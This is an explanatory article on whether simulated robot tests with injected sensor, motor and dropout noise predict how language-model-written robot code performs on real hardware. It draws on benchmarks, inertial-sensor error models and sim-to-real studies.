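# Do simulated tests with injected noise predict how AI-written robot code performs in the physical world?

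## What a simulated test of AI-written robot code is asked to predict

AI-written robot code is a program, written by a language model, that reads a robot's sensors and commands its motion. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text that include a great deal of computer code. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave a code-writing model a few plain-English commands, each with a short Python program that carried it out, and the model then wrote programs for new commands. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps, began doing the same work in 2026. Such agents now program robot arms, walking robots and drones, and Anthropic, which develops Claude,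 has asked whether the skill transfers to conventional weapons.

Much of the testing of AI-written robot code happens in software, without a robot. Li and colleagues observe that researchers rarely measure whether code that passes in simulation also passes on a physical robot.

### Programs, single commands and neural policies

The running example in Li and colleagues' survey is a household robot that has to put a moka pot on a stove. A language model can direct the robot one movement at a time. It receives a camera image, replies with a command such as "move the hand 3 cm to the left", waits for the robot to finish, and looks again. Each movement can take account of the latest image, but the process is slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 2 to 8 seconds for most text-only replies without extended reasoning, while the physics loops in its tests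 ran 10 to 125 times a second. A stationary arm can wait that long for its next command, but a walking robot falls over.

When a language model writes a program for a robot, it does its reasoning before the program runs and is not involved again until the program stops. For the pot, the code might find the pot in the camera image, estimate its position, choose a grasp on the handle, lift, move above the burner, lower and let go. The code can also contain its own feedback. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the order to move right until an apple comes into view becomes a two-line loop that keeps the sideways velocity at 0.1 as long as the object detector finds no apple. In the tests by Berman and colleagues, the model usually writes a single function that takes the latest sensor readings and returns the next motor command. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for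 comparing models), also lets the program store information from one control step to the next.

A trained neural policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Engineers typically train it on recorded demonstrations of the task, and its skill is stored in numerical weights that nobody can usefully edit by hand. A program, however, can be inspected and edited, so if the instruction changes to "the left burner", changing one target in the code may be enough. People wrote such robot programs for decades before language models existed, and *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the coding agent as a replacement for the human engineer.

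These approaches can also be combined. A program can call a neural policy for a difficult grasp, and *Embodied First Exam* (2026), another benchmark, treats training a policy as another option for a coding agent. A test score therefore measures a model together with one particular way of connecting it to a robot.

### The write-run-revise loop

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can program a small wheeled robot to cross a room and park at a charging dock. This test is invented, but its parts are similar to those of published tests.

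The brief states the task, the robot's size and sensors, the functions the code may call, and what counts as success, which here is stopping within 2 cm of the dock in under a minute. The choice of functions matters a good deal. Some versions of Fu and colleagues' benchmark supply ready-made operations that each handle a whole step of the task, while others supply only the low-level parts, such as a solver for joint angles, from which an engineer would build those operations.

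The agent also gets a workspace, an isolated folder of files. In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), the workspace holds a fixed document on the robot's functions, a Python file for the agent to edit, and read-only records of earlier runs.

When the agent submits its file, a simulator runs it. A simulator is software that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move and what the robot's sensors would measure. It works in steps of a few thousandths of a second. In each step, it computes the forces acting on the robot from the robot's position, its speed and the program's latest motor command, then uses those forces to update the position and speed. It then computes what the camera and distance sensor would measure at the new position, and the program uses those readings to produce its next command.

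Left at that, the simulated robot would have perfect sensors and motors. So evaluators add injected noise: random or systematic errors that they deliberately put into the simulated sensors, motors or surroundings. A distance reading in the docking test might follow the rule

reading = true distance + *b* + *e*

where *e* is a random error that changes with every reading and *b* is a systematic error, one that keeps its size and direction over the whole run. If *e* is typically a centimetre, the program can shrink it by averaging several readings. If *b* is 3 cm, no amount of averaging removes it, and the robot misses the dock unless the code finds some other way to detect the offset. Published tests use both sorts of difficulty. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RUIBench*, make their agents work out object positions from noisy depth measurements, and one navigation task by Berman and colleagues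 corrupts the robot's movement commands with a drift that builds up as it patrols four waypoints.

After the run, the agent receives feedback, which may be error messages and printed output, camera images, or a written description of what changed in the scene. Fu and colleagues compare all of these. Evaluators also decide whether to reveal the verdict. Bai and colleagues withhold it, so the agent has to judge for itself when the task is complete. In the docking test, the agent might find from the log that the robot hit the dock at speed, lengthen the braking distance in its code, and submit again, as a programmer would when debugging.

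Tests limit how long the loop can go on. The limit might be ten submissions or, as in the tests by Bai and colleagues, a fixed number of replies and 30 minutes per episode. Tests also differ in whether they reset the surroundings between attempts. In *EmbodiedEvo*, an error in the code does not undo what the robot has already done, so an object it has knocked over stays where it fell. A test that puts everything back before each attempt is easier because earlier mistakes don't carry over.

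In the docking test, the agent's last submission becomes a frozen program, meaning that its code no longer changes once testing begins. The evaluator runs it from starting positions and with random errors that the agent has not met before. Not every test has this stage. In the multi-turn versions of their benchmark, Fu and colleagues score the outcome of a whole session, including repairs, so the score describes how the agent performs more than how any one piece of code does.

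A test's score may be the share of runs that succeed, an average with partial credit, or the best of several runs, and these can differ widely. If runs are independent, a model that reaches the required standard in 30% of them has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of reaching it at least once in ten runs.

### Why evaluators use software

A physical trial requires a robot and often a person to supervise it and reset the scene afterwards. A simulator can run many copies of a trial at once, often faster than real time. For Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a study of drone control, the evaluators rebuilt each real task in software so that they could repeat it many times without setting up the physical demonstration. Berman and colleagues used a physical four-legged robot for part of their work, but could run only a few trials because they had to run them one at a time. Safety was also a concern.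 One model mistook a reflection in a glass door for its target and sent the robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it.

Simulated tests are also repeatable. Simulators generate random errors from a starting number, or seed, and the same seed reproduces the same errors. Two programs can then be tested under identical conditions, which is very hard to arrange on a laboratory floor. But Li and colleagues point out that rerunning the same program with the same seed confirms that a result reproduces without adding a new sample of how the program behaves when conditions vary.

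Some of these conveniences change the task. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between replies in their balancing and walking tests to measure what a model could do if it answered faster. Bai and colleagues instead let objects keep moving and counted every reply as taking a fixed 8 seconds. A simulator, unlike a physical robot, can also return to a saved moment halfway through a task or supply an object's exact position.

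### Four forecasts from one score

People usually test code on a simulated cart to forecast a later outcome, so the test's worth depends on its predictive validity, which is how well its score forecasts that outcome. The term comes from educational and psychological testing. An entrance exam has predictive validity for university grades if applicants with higher marks go on to earn higher grades, but the same exam may be worthless for forecasting who will drive safely. Because predictive validity depends on what a score is used for, it makes little sense to call a simulator "valid" without naming the use. Li and colleagues apply the same standard to cheap substitutes for expensive trials, judging them by how well they predict the later outcome as well as by how little they cost.

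A simulated test of robot code has to predict how the code will perform on a physical robot. The obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the same program performs in simulation and on the physical robot (also called the reality gap, as in the 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). *Physical AI* (2026) lists sources of this gap, three of which matter here. The simulated machine may move differently from the real one. The test may start from different layouts and positions than the robot will meet. Or the simulator may record a success where the real robot would fail, such as when a cart touches the dock without making electrical contact.

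Suppose three models, A, B and C, each write a docking program, and a team of engineers writes a reference program for the same robot. The figures below are invented long-run success rates, so chance does not affect them.

| Program | In the simulator | On the robot | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 58% | 34 |
| Model B | 81% | 44% | 37 |
| Engineers' reference | 75% | 50% | 25 |
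| Model C | 66% | 23% | 43 |

The injected noise in this example imitates the distance sensor perfectly. But the simulated floor grips the wheels better than the real one does, and all four programs tend to brake too late on the robot.

A simulated test may be asked to predict **the success rate of a frozen program on the robot**. A warehouse owner who wants to install model A's program needs this forecast, and here it is badly wrong, because the program succeeds in 92% of trials in the simulator but only 58% on the warehouse floor. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the forecast, because the gap ranges from 25 to 43 points depending on the program. Supporting such a forecast requires enough paired trials, in which the same program runs under matching conditions in the simulator and on the robot. With 20 robot trials and a true success rate of 58%, the standard error is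 √(0.58 × 0.42 / 20), or 11 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about 22 points either way. Twenty trials would therefore reveal the error in this example but miss a gap of 10 points.

**The order of models.** A developer comparing this year's model with last year's may only need to know which is better. The simulator ranked A above B above C, and so did the robot tests, because the missing physics hurt all three programs in a broadly similar way. The simulator would have got the order wrong if model A had earned its lead by braking late and hard, which works only on a floor with good grip. To trust the ordering, an evaluator needs robot results for a fair number of models, since random scores would put three models in the right order one time in six. The evaluator also needs several programs from each model, because a model given the same task twice will write two different programs,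 and Li and colleagues treat variation between programs as separate from variation between runs of one program. They also caution that a simulator's success at ranking policies is evidence about benchmarks, not about how an individual program will perform.

**Whether a model has passed a baseline.** A baseline is the reference performance that a model must reach to pass a task. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' test, people working with coding agents produced the reference solutions, and a model completes a task if it meets or exceeds them. In the docking example, models A and B both pass in the simulator, but only A passes on the robot. The simulator ranked the three models correctly, but its result for B was wrong because the engineers' program left a generous braking distance and lost less performance on the slippery floor than B's did. So the evidence has to include robot trials of both the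 reference program and the model's. The effort put into the baseline also matters. The seven people who wrote reference programs for Fu and colleagues could debug until they were satisfied, while a model gets one try in the single-turn versions of that test. Falling short of such a baseline is weak evidence that a model could not reach it with the same chance to debug.

**What a model could get working if it could test on the robot.** Model C's program parks successfully 66% of the time in the simulator and 23% of the time on the floor. Given the robot for an afternoon, model C may see the cart slide, double the braking distance and reach 85% by the fifth attempt. Neither earlier figure would have predicted that, because both describe code that nobody was allowed to repair. Anyone worried about what a determined user could build with a model's help needs this forecast more than the other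 three, and a frozen program's failure on hardware is weak evidence for it. A simulated test can also overestimate what an agent could get working on the robot. An agent that found its solution through hundreds of simulated crashes, each with an instant reset, may get nowhere with thirty physical attempts and a battery to recharge. To measure this directly, an evaluator can let the agent develop its code on the robot within a stated budget of attempts, hours and human help, then freeze the program and count how often it works.

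## Setting the injected noise and checking it against recorded data

The docking test added a random error and a systematic error to the distance readings. Evaluators can also make errors drift over time, omit or delay readings, or vary the wind and the robot's mass and motors. They have to set the size of each disturbance, and the wrong sizes can make the test far easier or far harder than the physical task. Recordings from a real robot are the best source for these sizes, although every method of extracting them leaves something out.

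### Errors in motion sensors

Drones and walking robots carry accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the robot is turning. When a drone loses GPS, its program can still estimate position by adding up the accelerations to get speed and the speeds to get distance, but this also adds up any errors.

Independent random error, or white noise, is a fresh random number in every reading:

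reading = true value + σ·*n*

where *n* has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Data sheets usually give a noise density *N* instead of σ, because σ depends on how often the sensor reports. For *f* readings a second, σ = *N*√*f*. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives what this does to position. After *t* seconds the typical error is *N*·*t*^1.5/√3, so a density of 0.002 m/s²/√Hz gives about 4 cm after 10 seconds. That density is realistic, since Woodman measured 0.0011 to 0.0020 on the three accelerometers of a small commercial sensor, the Xsens Mtx.

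A constant offset *b* in the measured acceleration gives a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An offset of 0.05 m/s² gives an error of 2.5 m after 10 seconds, nearly 70 times the error from the white noise. Even with a good sensor, a program that misjudges the drone's tilt by 0.3° produces about the same offset, because it counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

So a test that injects only the white noise is easy to pass. If the drone has to stay within 1 m of its course during a ten-second GPS outage, a program that uses uncorrected accelerometer readings will pass with white noise but fail with the offset. A better program estimates the offset while GPS is working and subtracts it, but only a test that includes an offset will show the difference between the two programs.

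White noise on the gyroscope does much more damage, because it makes the program's estimate of tilt wander, and the program then counts part of gravity as horizontal acceleration. Woodman measured about 0.078° per √second on the Mtx gyroscopes. If *N* is that figure in radians and *g* is gravitational acceleration, the typical position error after *t* seconds is *gNt*^2.5/√20. The table compares the three errors for a program with no other sensor to correct them.

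| Error | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer white noise, 0.002 m/s²/√Hz | 4 cm | 19 cm | 54 cm |
| Accelerometer offset, 0.05 m/s² | 2.5 m | 22.5 m | 90 m |
| Gyroscope white noise, 0.078°/√s | 0.9 m | 15 m | 83 m |

In Woodman's 500 one-minute recordings of a stationary Mtx, the computed position drifted by 153 m on average, and removing the accelerometer noise made almost no difference. An evaluator who adds noise to the accelerometer but not to the gyroscope therefore leaves out the larger source of drift.

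Offsets also drift. MVSim, a robot simulator, models this as a random walk, in which the offset takes a small random step each time the simulator advances by Δ*t*:

new offset = old offset + σ_drift·√Δ*t*·*n*

Woodman regards the random walk as a good approximation only over short periods, because its offset can grow without limit while a real sensor's stays within some range. *Inertial Error Integration*, a teaching demonstration from the U.S. Air Force Academy, also includes a Gauss-Markov model, which multiplies the previous offset by a number slightly below 1 at each step to pull it back towards zero.

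An evaluator can easily get these settings wrong by a large factor. MVSim's white-noise setting is the standard deviation of a single reading. Suppose an evaluator fills it with a noise density of 0.002 m/s²/√Hz, copied from the data sheet of a sensor that reports 100 times a second. The standard deviation should be 0.02 m/s², so the injected noise is ten times too small.

### What a motionless recording can supply

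Engineers usually estimate white noise and drift with Allan variance, a method that physicists developed for clocks. They leave the sensor still and record it for hours (Woodman used 12 hours at 100 readings a second). Then they cut the recording into bins of length *t*, average the readings in each bin, and compare neighbouring averages:

Allan variance(*t*) = ½ × average of (next bin's average − this bin's average)²

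They repeat this for many bin lengths and plot the square root against *t* on logarithmic axes. White noise appears as a line with a slope of −½, and its height at one second is the noise density. The curve flattens as the bins get longer, and its lowest value measures the slow drift, which was about 0.0003 m/s² for the Mtx accelerometers. MathWorks' *Inertial Sensor Noise Analysis Using Allan Variance* follows the same steps for a gyroscope and uses the fitted values in a simulated gyroscope.

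The formula uses only differences between neighbouring averages, so a constant offset cancels out. An evaluator who sets up a simulator from an Allan plot alone will leave the offset at zero and unintentionally build the easy version of the ten-second test. The offset must be measured separately. For an accelerometer, Woodman describes mounting the device on a turntable with precisely controlled orientation, because any unknown tilt looks just like an offset.

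A bench test with the sensor still and at a steady temperature also misses motor vibration and the shift in offset as the electronics warm up. Scale errors, such as a gyroscope reading 1% too high, appear only when the robot turns. Even drift can be hard to measure. Project Aria's *imu noise model*, part of the documentation for Meta's research glasses, reports that 24 hours of data were not enough to measure it confidently, and that real sensor chips fit the standard model rather poorly. Data sheets are not a reliable substitute for measurement. According to *Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data*, they are often incomplete, and manufacturing differences make them inaccurate for any one device.

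### Missing and late readings

The simplest model of dropout deletes each reading independently with probability *p*. With a GPS receiver that reports five times a second and *p* = 10%, the chance of losing all five readings in a given second is 1 in 100,000. Real outages remove many readings in a row. For example, a drone that flies under a bridge loses every reading until it comes out the other side.

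In a more realistic model, a working sensor has a small probability *q* of failing at each step and a failed sensor has a probability *r* of recovering, so the average outage lasts 1/*r* readings. The evaluator can estimate both probabilities from the timestamps in a flight log by counting the gaps and averaging their length. The length matters more than the total share of lost readings. With an offset of 0.05 m/s², one ten-second outage produces a position error of 2.5 m, while ten separate one-second outages produce errors of only 2.5 cm each if the program corrects its position and speed whenever GPS returns.

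With a delay of *d* seconds, the reading that arrives at time *t* is the true value from time *t* − *d*, so the position error is roughly speed times delay. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report a 40-millisecond delay between sensing and acting for Swift, their autonomous racing drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 1.1 m in that time. Delay can also make a robot unstable, because the program keeps correcting a tilt that has already changed. An evaluator can estimate the delay by shifting the recorded commands in time until they best match the recorded motion.

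### Mass, motors and wind

Variation in the robot itself usually takes the form of a percentage error that stays fixed for a run:

mass = nominal mass × (1 + δ₁), thrust = commanded thrust × (1 + δ₂)

If a drone is 10% heavier than its program assumes and its motors are 10% weaker, the thrust meant for hovering supports only 0.9/1.1, or 82%, of its weight. A program without feedback would let the drone sink 0.9 m in the first second, so a constant error in mass or thrust is a severe test of it. The same error is a fairly mild test of almost any competent program, because such a program measures the drone's height and keeps adding thrust for as long as the drone is too low, which corrects the height.

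Wind models commonly combine a steady average with random gusts. A weather station or the drone's drift can supply the average, and the gusts usually come from a standard turbulence formula.

For properties that nobody can weigh or read off a label, engineers replay recorded commands. They feed the commands from a real flight into the simulator, starting from the same position and speed, and adjust the unknown values until they minimise

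sum of (recorded position − simulated position)²

over the flight. *LLMPhy* hands this work to a language model, which writes Python programs containing guesses for the physical values, runs them in a physics engine and uses the mismatch to improve the guesses.

Different simulator settings can fit the same recording equally well, though. If a simulated drone is made 10% heavier and its motors 10% stronger, its recording in a hover stays the same, but the same gust will push it less. An evaluator can catch wrong settings by fitting the simulator to some flights and checking its predictions on others that include different manoeuvres.

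### DroneBench as a specification

DroneBench, a closed-source benchmark that the aerospace autonomy engineer Josh Holder built in early 2026, includes several of these difficulties in its pass criteria. Its four tasks for coding agents all run in software. In the estimation task, the agent's code must estimate a drone's position and velocity from infrequent GPS and accelerometer readings, with typical (root-mean-square) errors below 1 m and 0.5 m/s, and keep track of position through temporary outages of either sensor. In the flight-control task, the drone must finish within 10 cm of its target on three flights and meet the requirements with mass and motor effectiveness each off by up to 10%. The other two tasks are controlling an unknown system under a constant disturbance and training a neural network to steer from images.

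The controller for the unknown system also needs a phase margin above 30°. Phase margin measures how much extra lag a feedback loop can take before it oscillates. For a loop that responds at around 5 radians per second, 30° allows about 0.1 seconds of extra delay, so this requirement protects against late readings even though the task does not inject any.

The difficulty of the estimation task depends on the length of the outages and the size of any sensor offset, which the published requirements don't specify. With short outages and only white noise, a program that ignores offsets would stay well within 1 m. The 10% allowances on mass and motors are round numbers, and Holder does not tie them to measurements of a particular drone.

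Holder reports that recent models succeeded more than half the time and that Claude improved from about 20% to 60% in three months. Claude Opus 4.6 had some success on every task, though Holder ran the expensive image task only once per model. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The agents were limited to 15 to 30 attempts and saw a general description of the requirements but not the scoring code.

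Holder calls the first version of the benchmark "in some sense the easiest possible version", wants harder tasks on real hardware, and considers it unclear how large the gap to the physical world is. Holder still concludes that a language model can unpack an unfamiliar drone and learn by experiment how it responds. The benchmark supports this only for a simulated black box, with 15 attempts and no consequences for a crash.

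### Fitting the noise to real flights

Instead of choosing a type of noise and then its size, an engineer can record what the simulator gets wrong and feed that back in. The leftover error, or residual, is

residual = value measured on the robot − value the simulator predicted

Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, whose controller is a trained neural network, not written code. They flew the drone around the race track for about 50 seconds while an external camera system tracked its true position. From the recordings they fitted one model for the errors in Swift's estimates of its own position, velocity and tilt, and another for the accelerations their physics equations missed. Then they continued training the controller in the corrected simulator.

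The residuals in Swift's estimates varied randomly from flight to flight but drifted smoothly within each flight, so Kaufmann and colleagues sampled whole error histories instead of drawing a fresh number for each reading. The residuals in the physics were largely the same each time the drone did the same thing. Treating them as random noise would have been a mistake, because a controller can learn to compensate for a repeatable error. The team handled the battery similarly, fitting motor speed to the voltage and command in the flight logs, since a given command spins the motors more slowly as the voltage drops.

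The common alternative is domain randomisation, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator's properties during training so that the controller can't depend on any one value. For AI-written robot code, the equivalent is to let the agent revise its program against many randomly chosen values of mass, friction and sensor error. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation. Swift's approach worked in every setting, while a controller trained with domain randomisation flew the track under ideal conditions but did not complete a lap once they added either the fitted sensor errors or more accurate aerodynamics.

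That comparison favours Swift, as Kaufmann and colleagues partly acknowledge, because the rival had no access to the real-flight data. When they also gave the rival methods the sensor-error model, those methods completed more of the track, but only Swift finished it reliably. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in domain randomisation, which struggles with conditions outside the range it covered. Even a wide range of random values helps little if it doesn't include errors with the same shape as the real one.

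Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, so 50 seconds of data were enough for a very good simulator of one drone on one track, but not for much beyond that. The system assumes its surroundings look as they did during training, and it can fail when the lighting changes. Mehboob, Habel and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive SINDy*, fitted wind forces as a residual and flew a real drone in wind of up to 2 m/s. That is a light breeze, so the flights provide little evidence about strong gusts.

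Testing many different programs with the same injected noise adds another difficulty, because each program partly creates its own sensor errors. Flying fast blurs the camera image, and turning away from a gate removes a landmark. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated comparison, the sensor errors did not depend on whether the controller kept the gates in view, so a controller that looked away avoided the larger errors it would have had on a real drone.

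### Replaying real flights in the simulator

In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) of Vanderbilt University checked a simulator by repeating real flights inside it. They had trained a neural network to help a conventional controller hold an eight-rotor drone on course in wind. They had taken most of the usual precautions in training. They varied the wind and flight direction, added noise to the readings, and let the network act only every half second to imitate the delay between a ground computer and the drone. The half-second interval makes the drone's commands out of date, but it doesn't reproduce a fixed transmission delay.

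After five full outdoor flights, Coursey and colleagues estimated the wind for each one. They had commanded the drone to hold its height but not its position, and they took its average drift as the wind. They then repeated the flights in simulation with that wind plus artificial turbulence.

On the shorter course, the real drone strayed 1.18 m from its path on average, compared with 0.49 m in simulation. The largest deviations were 4.6 m for the real drone and 2.0 m in simulation. The ratio of real to simulated deviation was almost the same on the longer course. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how far the drone is allowed to stray. Neither drone ever left a corridor extending 5 m either side of the path. With a 2 m limit, the simulated drone stayed inside for the whole short course, but the real one was outside 16% of the time.

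To find the cause, Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measurement in the real and simulated flights. The biggest mismatch was in the drone's heading, because the real autopilot turned the drone to face each waypoint while the simulated drone always faced the same way. A neural network trained on simulated data fit the real data worst when the drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated drone. No setting for sensor noise would have removed this mismatch, because the simulator and the drone were running different control modes.

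The heading may not explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the real drone also used a different autopilot from the simulated one, and the wind estimate was rough. Coursey and colleagues suggest either fixing the heading on the real drone or letting the simulated controller turn the drone. New flights after either change would show how much of the difference remains.

Comparing distributions is a good way to find a mismatch like this one, but it ignores the order of the readings. Shuffling a slowly drifting error leaves its distribution unchanged but makes the position error it causes far smaller. An evaluator who matches distributions should also check how errors persist from one reading to the next, for example with an Allan plot of both recordings.

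### Artificial noise and natural variation

A program that copes well with injected noise may not cope with variation that nobody designed. The most thorough evidence on this comes from image recognition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, blur and fake weather, while others used unaltered photographs, including a new set that co-author Benjamin Recht and others had collected earlier in the same way as the original test images.

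A better classifier tends to do better on every test, and this could make artificial noise look more informative than it is. Taori and colleagues therefore measured

effective robustness = accuracy under the new condition − accuracy expected from the standard test score

Once they had allowed for general ability in this way, robustness to artificial corruption barely predicted robustness on the new photographs. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They add that robustness to a particular kind of corruption may still predict robustness to a particular natural change.

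Driving scenes offer a more direct match between artificial and real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared scores on artificially altered images with scores on real photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The overall correlation was 0.76, but it varied a great deal with the condition:

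| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so an effect's name, or how natural it looks to a person, is a poor guide to its value in a test. Agnihotri and colleagues also compared raw scores, so some of their 0.76 may come from certain models being better at everything, which Taori and colleagues had allowed for. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to pick the best model for bad weather, but it does matter for estimating how much a given model's performance will drop in fog.

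*REALM* (2025) provides the closest evidence for robots. It compared three neural policies on a real robot arm and in a matching simulation, across seven tasks and five kinds of disturbance. In nearly 800 pairs of runs, progress in simulation correlated highly with progress on the arm. This shows that a simulator can predict the effect of a disturbance that is chosen in advance and reproduced both in simulation and on the real robot. Many benchmarks lack this check. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), for example, disturbs the robot's joints, the lighting and the camera view in simulation, but it reports agreement with real robots by task, not by disturbance.

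Variation that nobody chose is the harder case. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) points out that the randomness in a simulated benchmark comes from a list that its designers fixed beforehand. None of these studies tested AI-written robot code, and a program that reads distances from a laser has little in common with an image classifier, so the correlations don't carry over. The same reason for doubt applies, because an agent that revises its code against one kind of noise may end up with a program that suits only that kind.

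### Noise that raises the score

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a case where more noise made a test easier, although evaluators generally assume it makes tests harder. They gave a language model 20 moves to free a particular part of a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. The model chose each move itself rather than writing code.

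On a physical robot, OpenAI's o1 model solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of every part. With images, it reached that success rate after 11 moves instead of 15, even though it misread the result of about a fifth of its moves.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping, and tested this in simulation with an older model, GPT-4o. They gave the model false reports of a move's result with a set probability, from 0% to 60%, and ran 30 trials at each level. The model succeeded in 23% of trials when every report was accurate. It did best when 40% of reports were false, succeeding about 2.85 times as often, or in roughly two-thirds of trials. Reports that are wrong 40% of the time are only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, so the model can hardly have improved by reasoning from better information.

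The likely explanation is that the noise broke up loops. With perfect reports, about 80% of trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more moves, and the share fell by about a quarter at the 40% level. If a move fails and nothing changes, the model is shown the same situation again and tends to repeat the move. A false report changes what the model is shown, which leads to a different move. Zenkri and Brock consider this mechanism plausible but not proven for the robot, because they used a different model there. They also note that both models are outdated.

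Noise can help a language-model agent by breaking it out of repetitive reasoning, but probably not on most tasks. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) lists noisy inputs among the reasons why these agents do worse outside controlled tests. A frozen program doesn't use a language model while it runs, so noise can't help it in this way. However, a coding agent that keeps resubmitting the same failed fix might benefit from a misleading log.

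An evaluator can't learn any of this from a score at a single noise level. The evaluator needs to run the same programs with the noise off and then at several levels. The benchmark by Fu and colleagues already has noiseless and noisy tiers, which allow part of that comparison. If scores rise as the noise increases, the evaluator should read the logs before concluding that the model is robust.

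## Finding the physical effects that noise does not cover

Injected noise only disturbs the quantities that an evaluator has thought to disturb. Suppose the docking cart brakes from 1 m/s by locking its wheels. Its stopping distance is

distance = speed² / (2 × μ × *g*)

where μ is the friction between wheels and floor. If μ is 0.6 in the simulator, the cart stops in 8.5 cm. If μ is 0.4 on the real floor, it needs 12.7 cm, so a program that brakes at the last safe moment in the simulator runs 4.2 cm too far and hits the dock. Adding more noise to the distance sensor would never reveal this. Varying the friction would, but only if the evaluator had thought of friction, so it helps to have a systematic way of listing what a simulator leaves out or gets wrong.

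### Following a signal around the robot

The evaluator can make the list by following a signal through the robot. Light reaches a camera, the camera's electronics turn it into an image, and a cable or radio link carries the image to a computer. The program computes a command, a low-level controller converts the command into electric current, a motor turns, and a wheel or gripper pushes against something. At each stage, the evaluator writes down what the simulator does and what the robot does. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* provides a good checklist because it pairs each common difference with the symptom it causes.

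The evaluator then works out whether each difference makes the simulated test too easy or too hard, and checks the robot's logs for signs of that difference.

| Effect left out or simplified | Likely error in the test | Signs in the robot's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Too easy if surfaces grip too well, too hard if simulated grasps are unstable | Wheels turn further than the robot travels, or an object shifts inside a closed gripper |
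| Motor lag, dead zones and loose gears | Too easy | Small commands produce no movement, or joints trail behind their commands |
| Camera artefacts | Usually too easy | Object detection fails during fast turns or in front of bright windows |
| Gaps in depth images | Too easy | Missing pixels cluster at edges and on shiny surfaces |
| Reflections | Too easy | The estimated position of a target lies beyond a wall or door |
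| Computing delay | Too easy | The time between a reading and the resulting command is long or irregular |
| Battery | Too easy | Voltage dips during hard acceleration, and failures increase late in a charge |
| Wear and heat | Too easy | The same program gets worse over weeks, or as the motors warm up |
| Connecting to the hardware | Too easy | Readings are missing, commands go unanswered, or axes are reversed |
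| Built-in controllers and safety stops | Too hard without the real robot's balancing software, too easy without its safety stops | The robot corrects itself, slows or freezes without a command from the program |

Some differences between simulation and reality don't matter for a particular program. A cart that approaches the dock at 10 cm/s needs only about a millimetre to stop on either floor, so the wrong friction value makes no practical difference. This is why *The Reality Gap in Robotics* distinguishes differences between the simulated and real surroundings from differences in how one program performs in them.

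**Contact** is among the hardest things to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a force-controlled robotic hand, explains that most simulators treat objects as rigid and simplify their shapes to reduce computation. They leave out much of how soft materials deform and how friction changes. These simplifications can make a program perform better or worse in simulation than on a real robot. If the simulator models a mug as a simple shape without hollows, it fills in the gap behind the handle, and a correct program that hooks a finger through the handle will fail in simulation. A real rubber fingertip also flattens against an object and may hold it better than a rigid simulated one.

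**Motors** in most simulators respond immediately and in exact proportion to the command, while real motors take time to respond and may ignore very small commands. Suppose the docking program sets its speed to half the remaining distance per second, a common way to slow down smoothly. In the simulator, the cart gets from 1 m to within 2 cm of the dock in about 8 seconds. If the real motors ignore any command below 2 cm/s, the cart stops about 4 cm away. Its log would show a steady command of just under 2 cm/s and no wheel movement.

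**Cameras and depth sensors** make systematic errors that random noise does not reproduce. Many cameras read an image row by row. If this takes 20 milliseconds and the robot is turning at 90° a second, the robot turns 1.8° between the first row and the last. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 60°, a vertical door frame then leans by about 19 pixels. Depth cameras often return nothing at the edges of objects, and many record the gap as zero. If a fifth of the pixels on an object 80 cm away are zeros, a program that averages all the pixels will place the object at 64 cm. Independent noise on every pixel would leave the average close to 80 cm.

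**Battery charge and wear** change during testing, unlike the fixed 10% errors in mass and thrust discussed earlier. A battery's voltage dips most when the motors draw the most current, so the robot is weakest during the most demanding movements. The size of the dip also depends on the battery's age and temperature. Running one reference program at the start and end of each day of trials helps separate these changes from differences between the programs under test.

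When the list is long, replaying a real run's commands in the simulator can show which items matter. This is the same method described earlier for fitting unknown values such as mass, but here it is used to find when the error between the simulated and recorded motion grows. Restarting the simulator from the recorded state every half second keeps earlier errors from carrying over. If the error stays small while an arm moves through the air but jumps when it touches a cup, the contact model is the likely cause. The method only covers situations in the recording, so a log of slow, careful driving can't show how well the simulator models skidding.

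### Running the real software and the real computer

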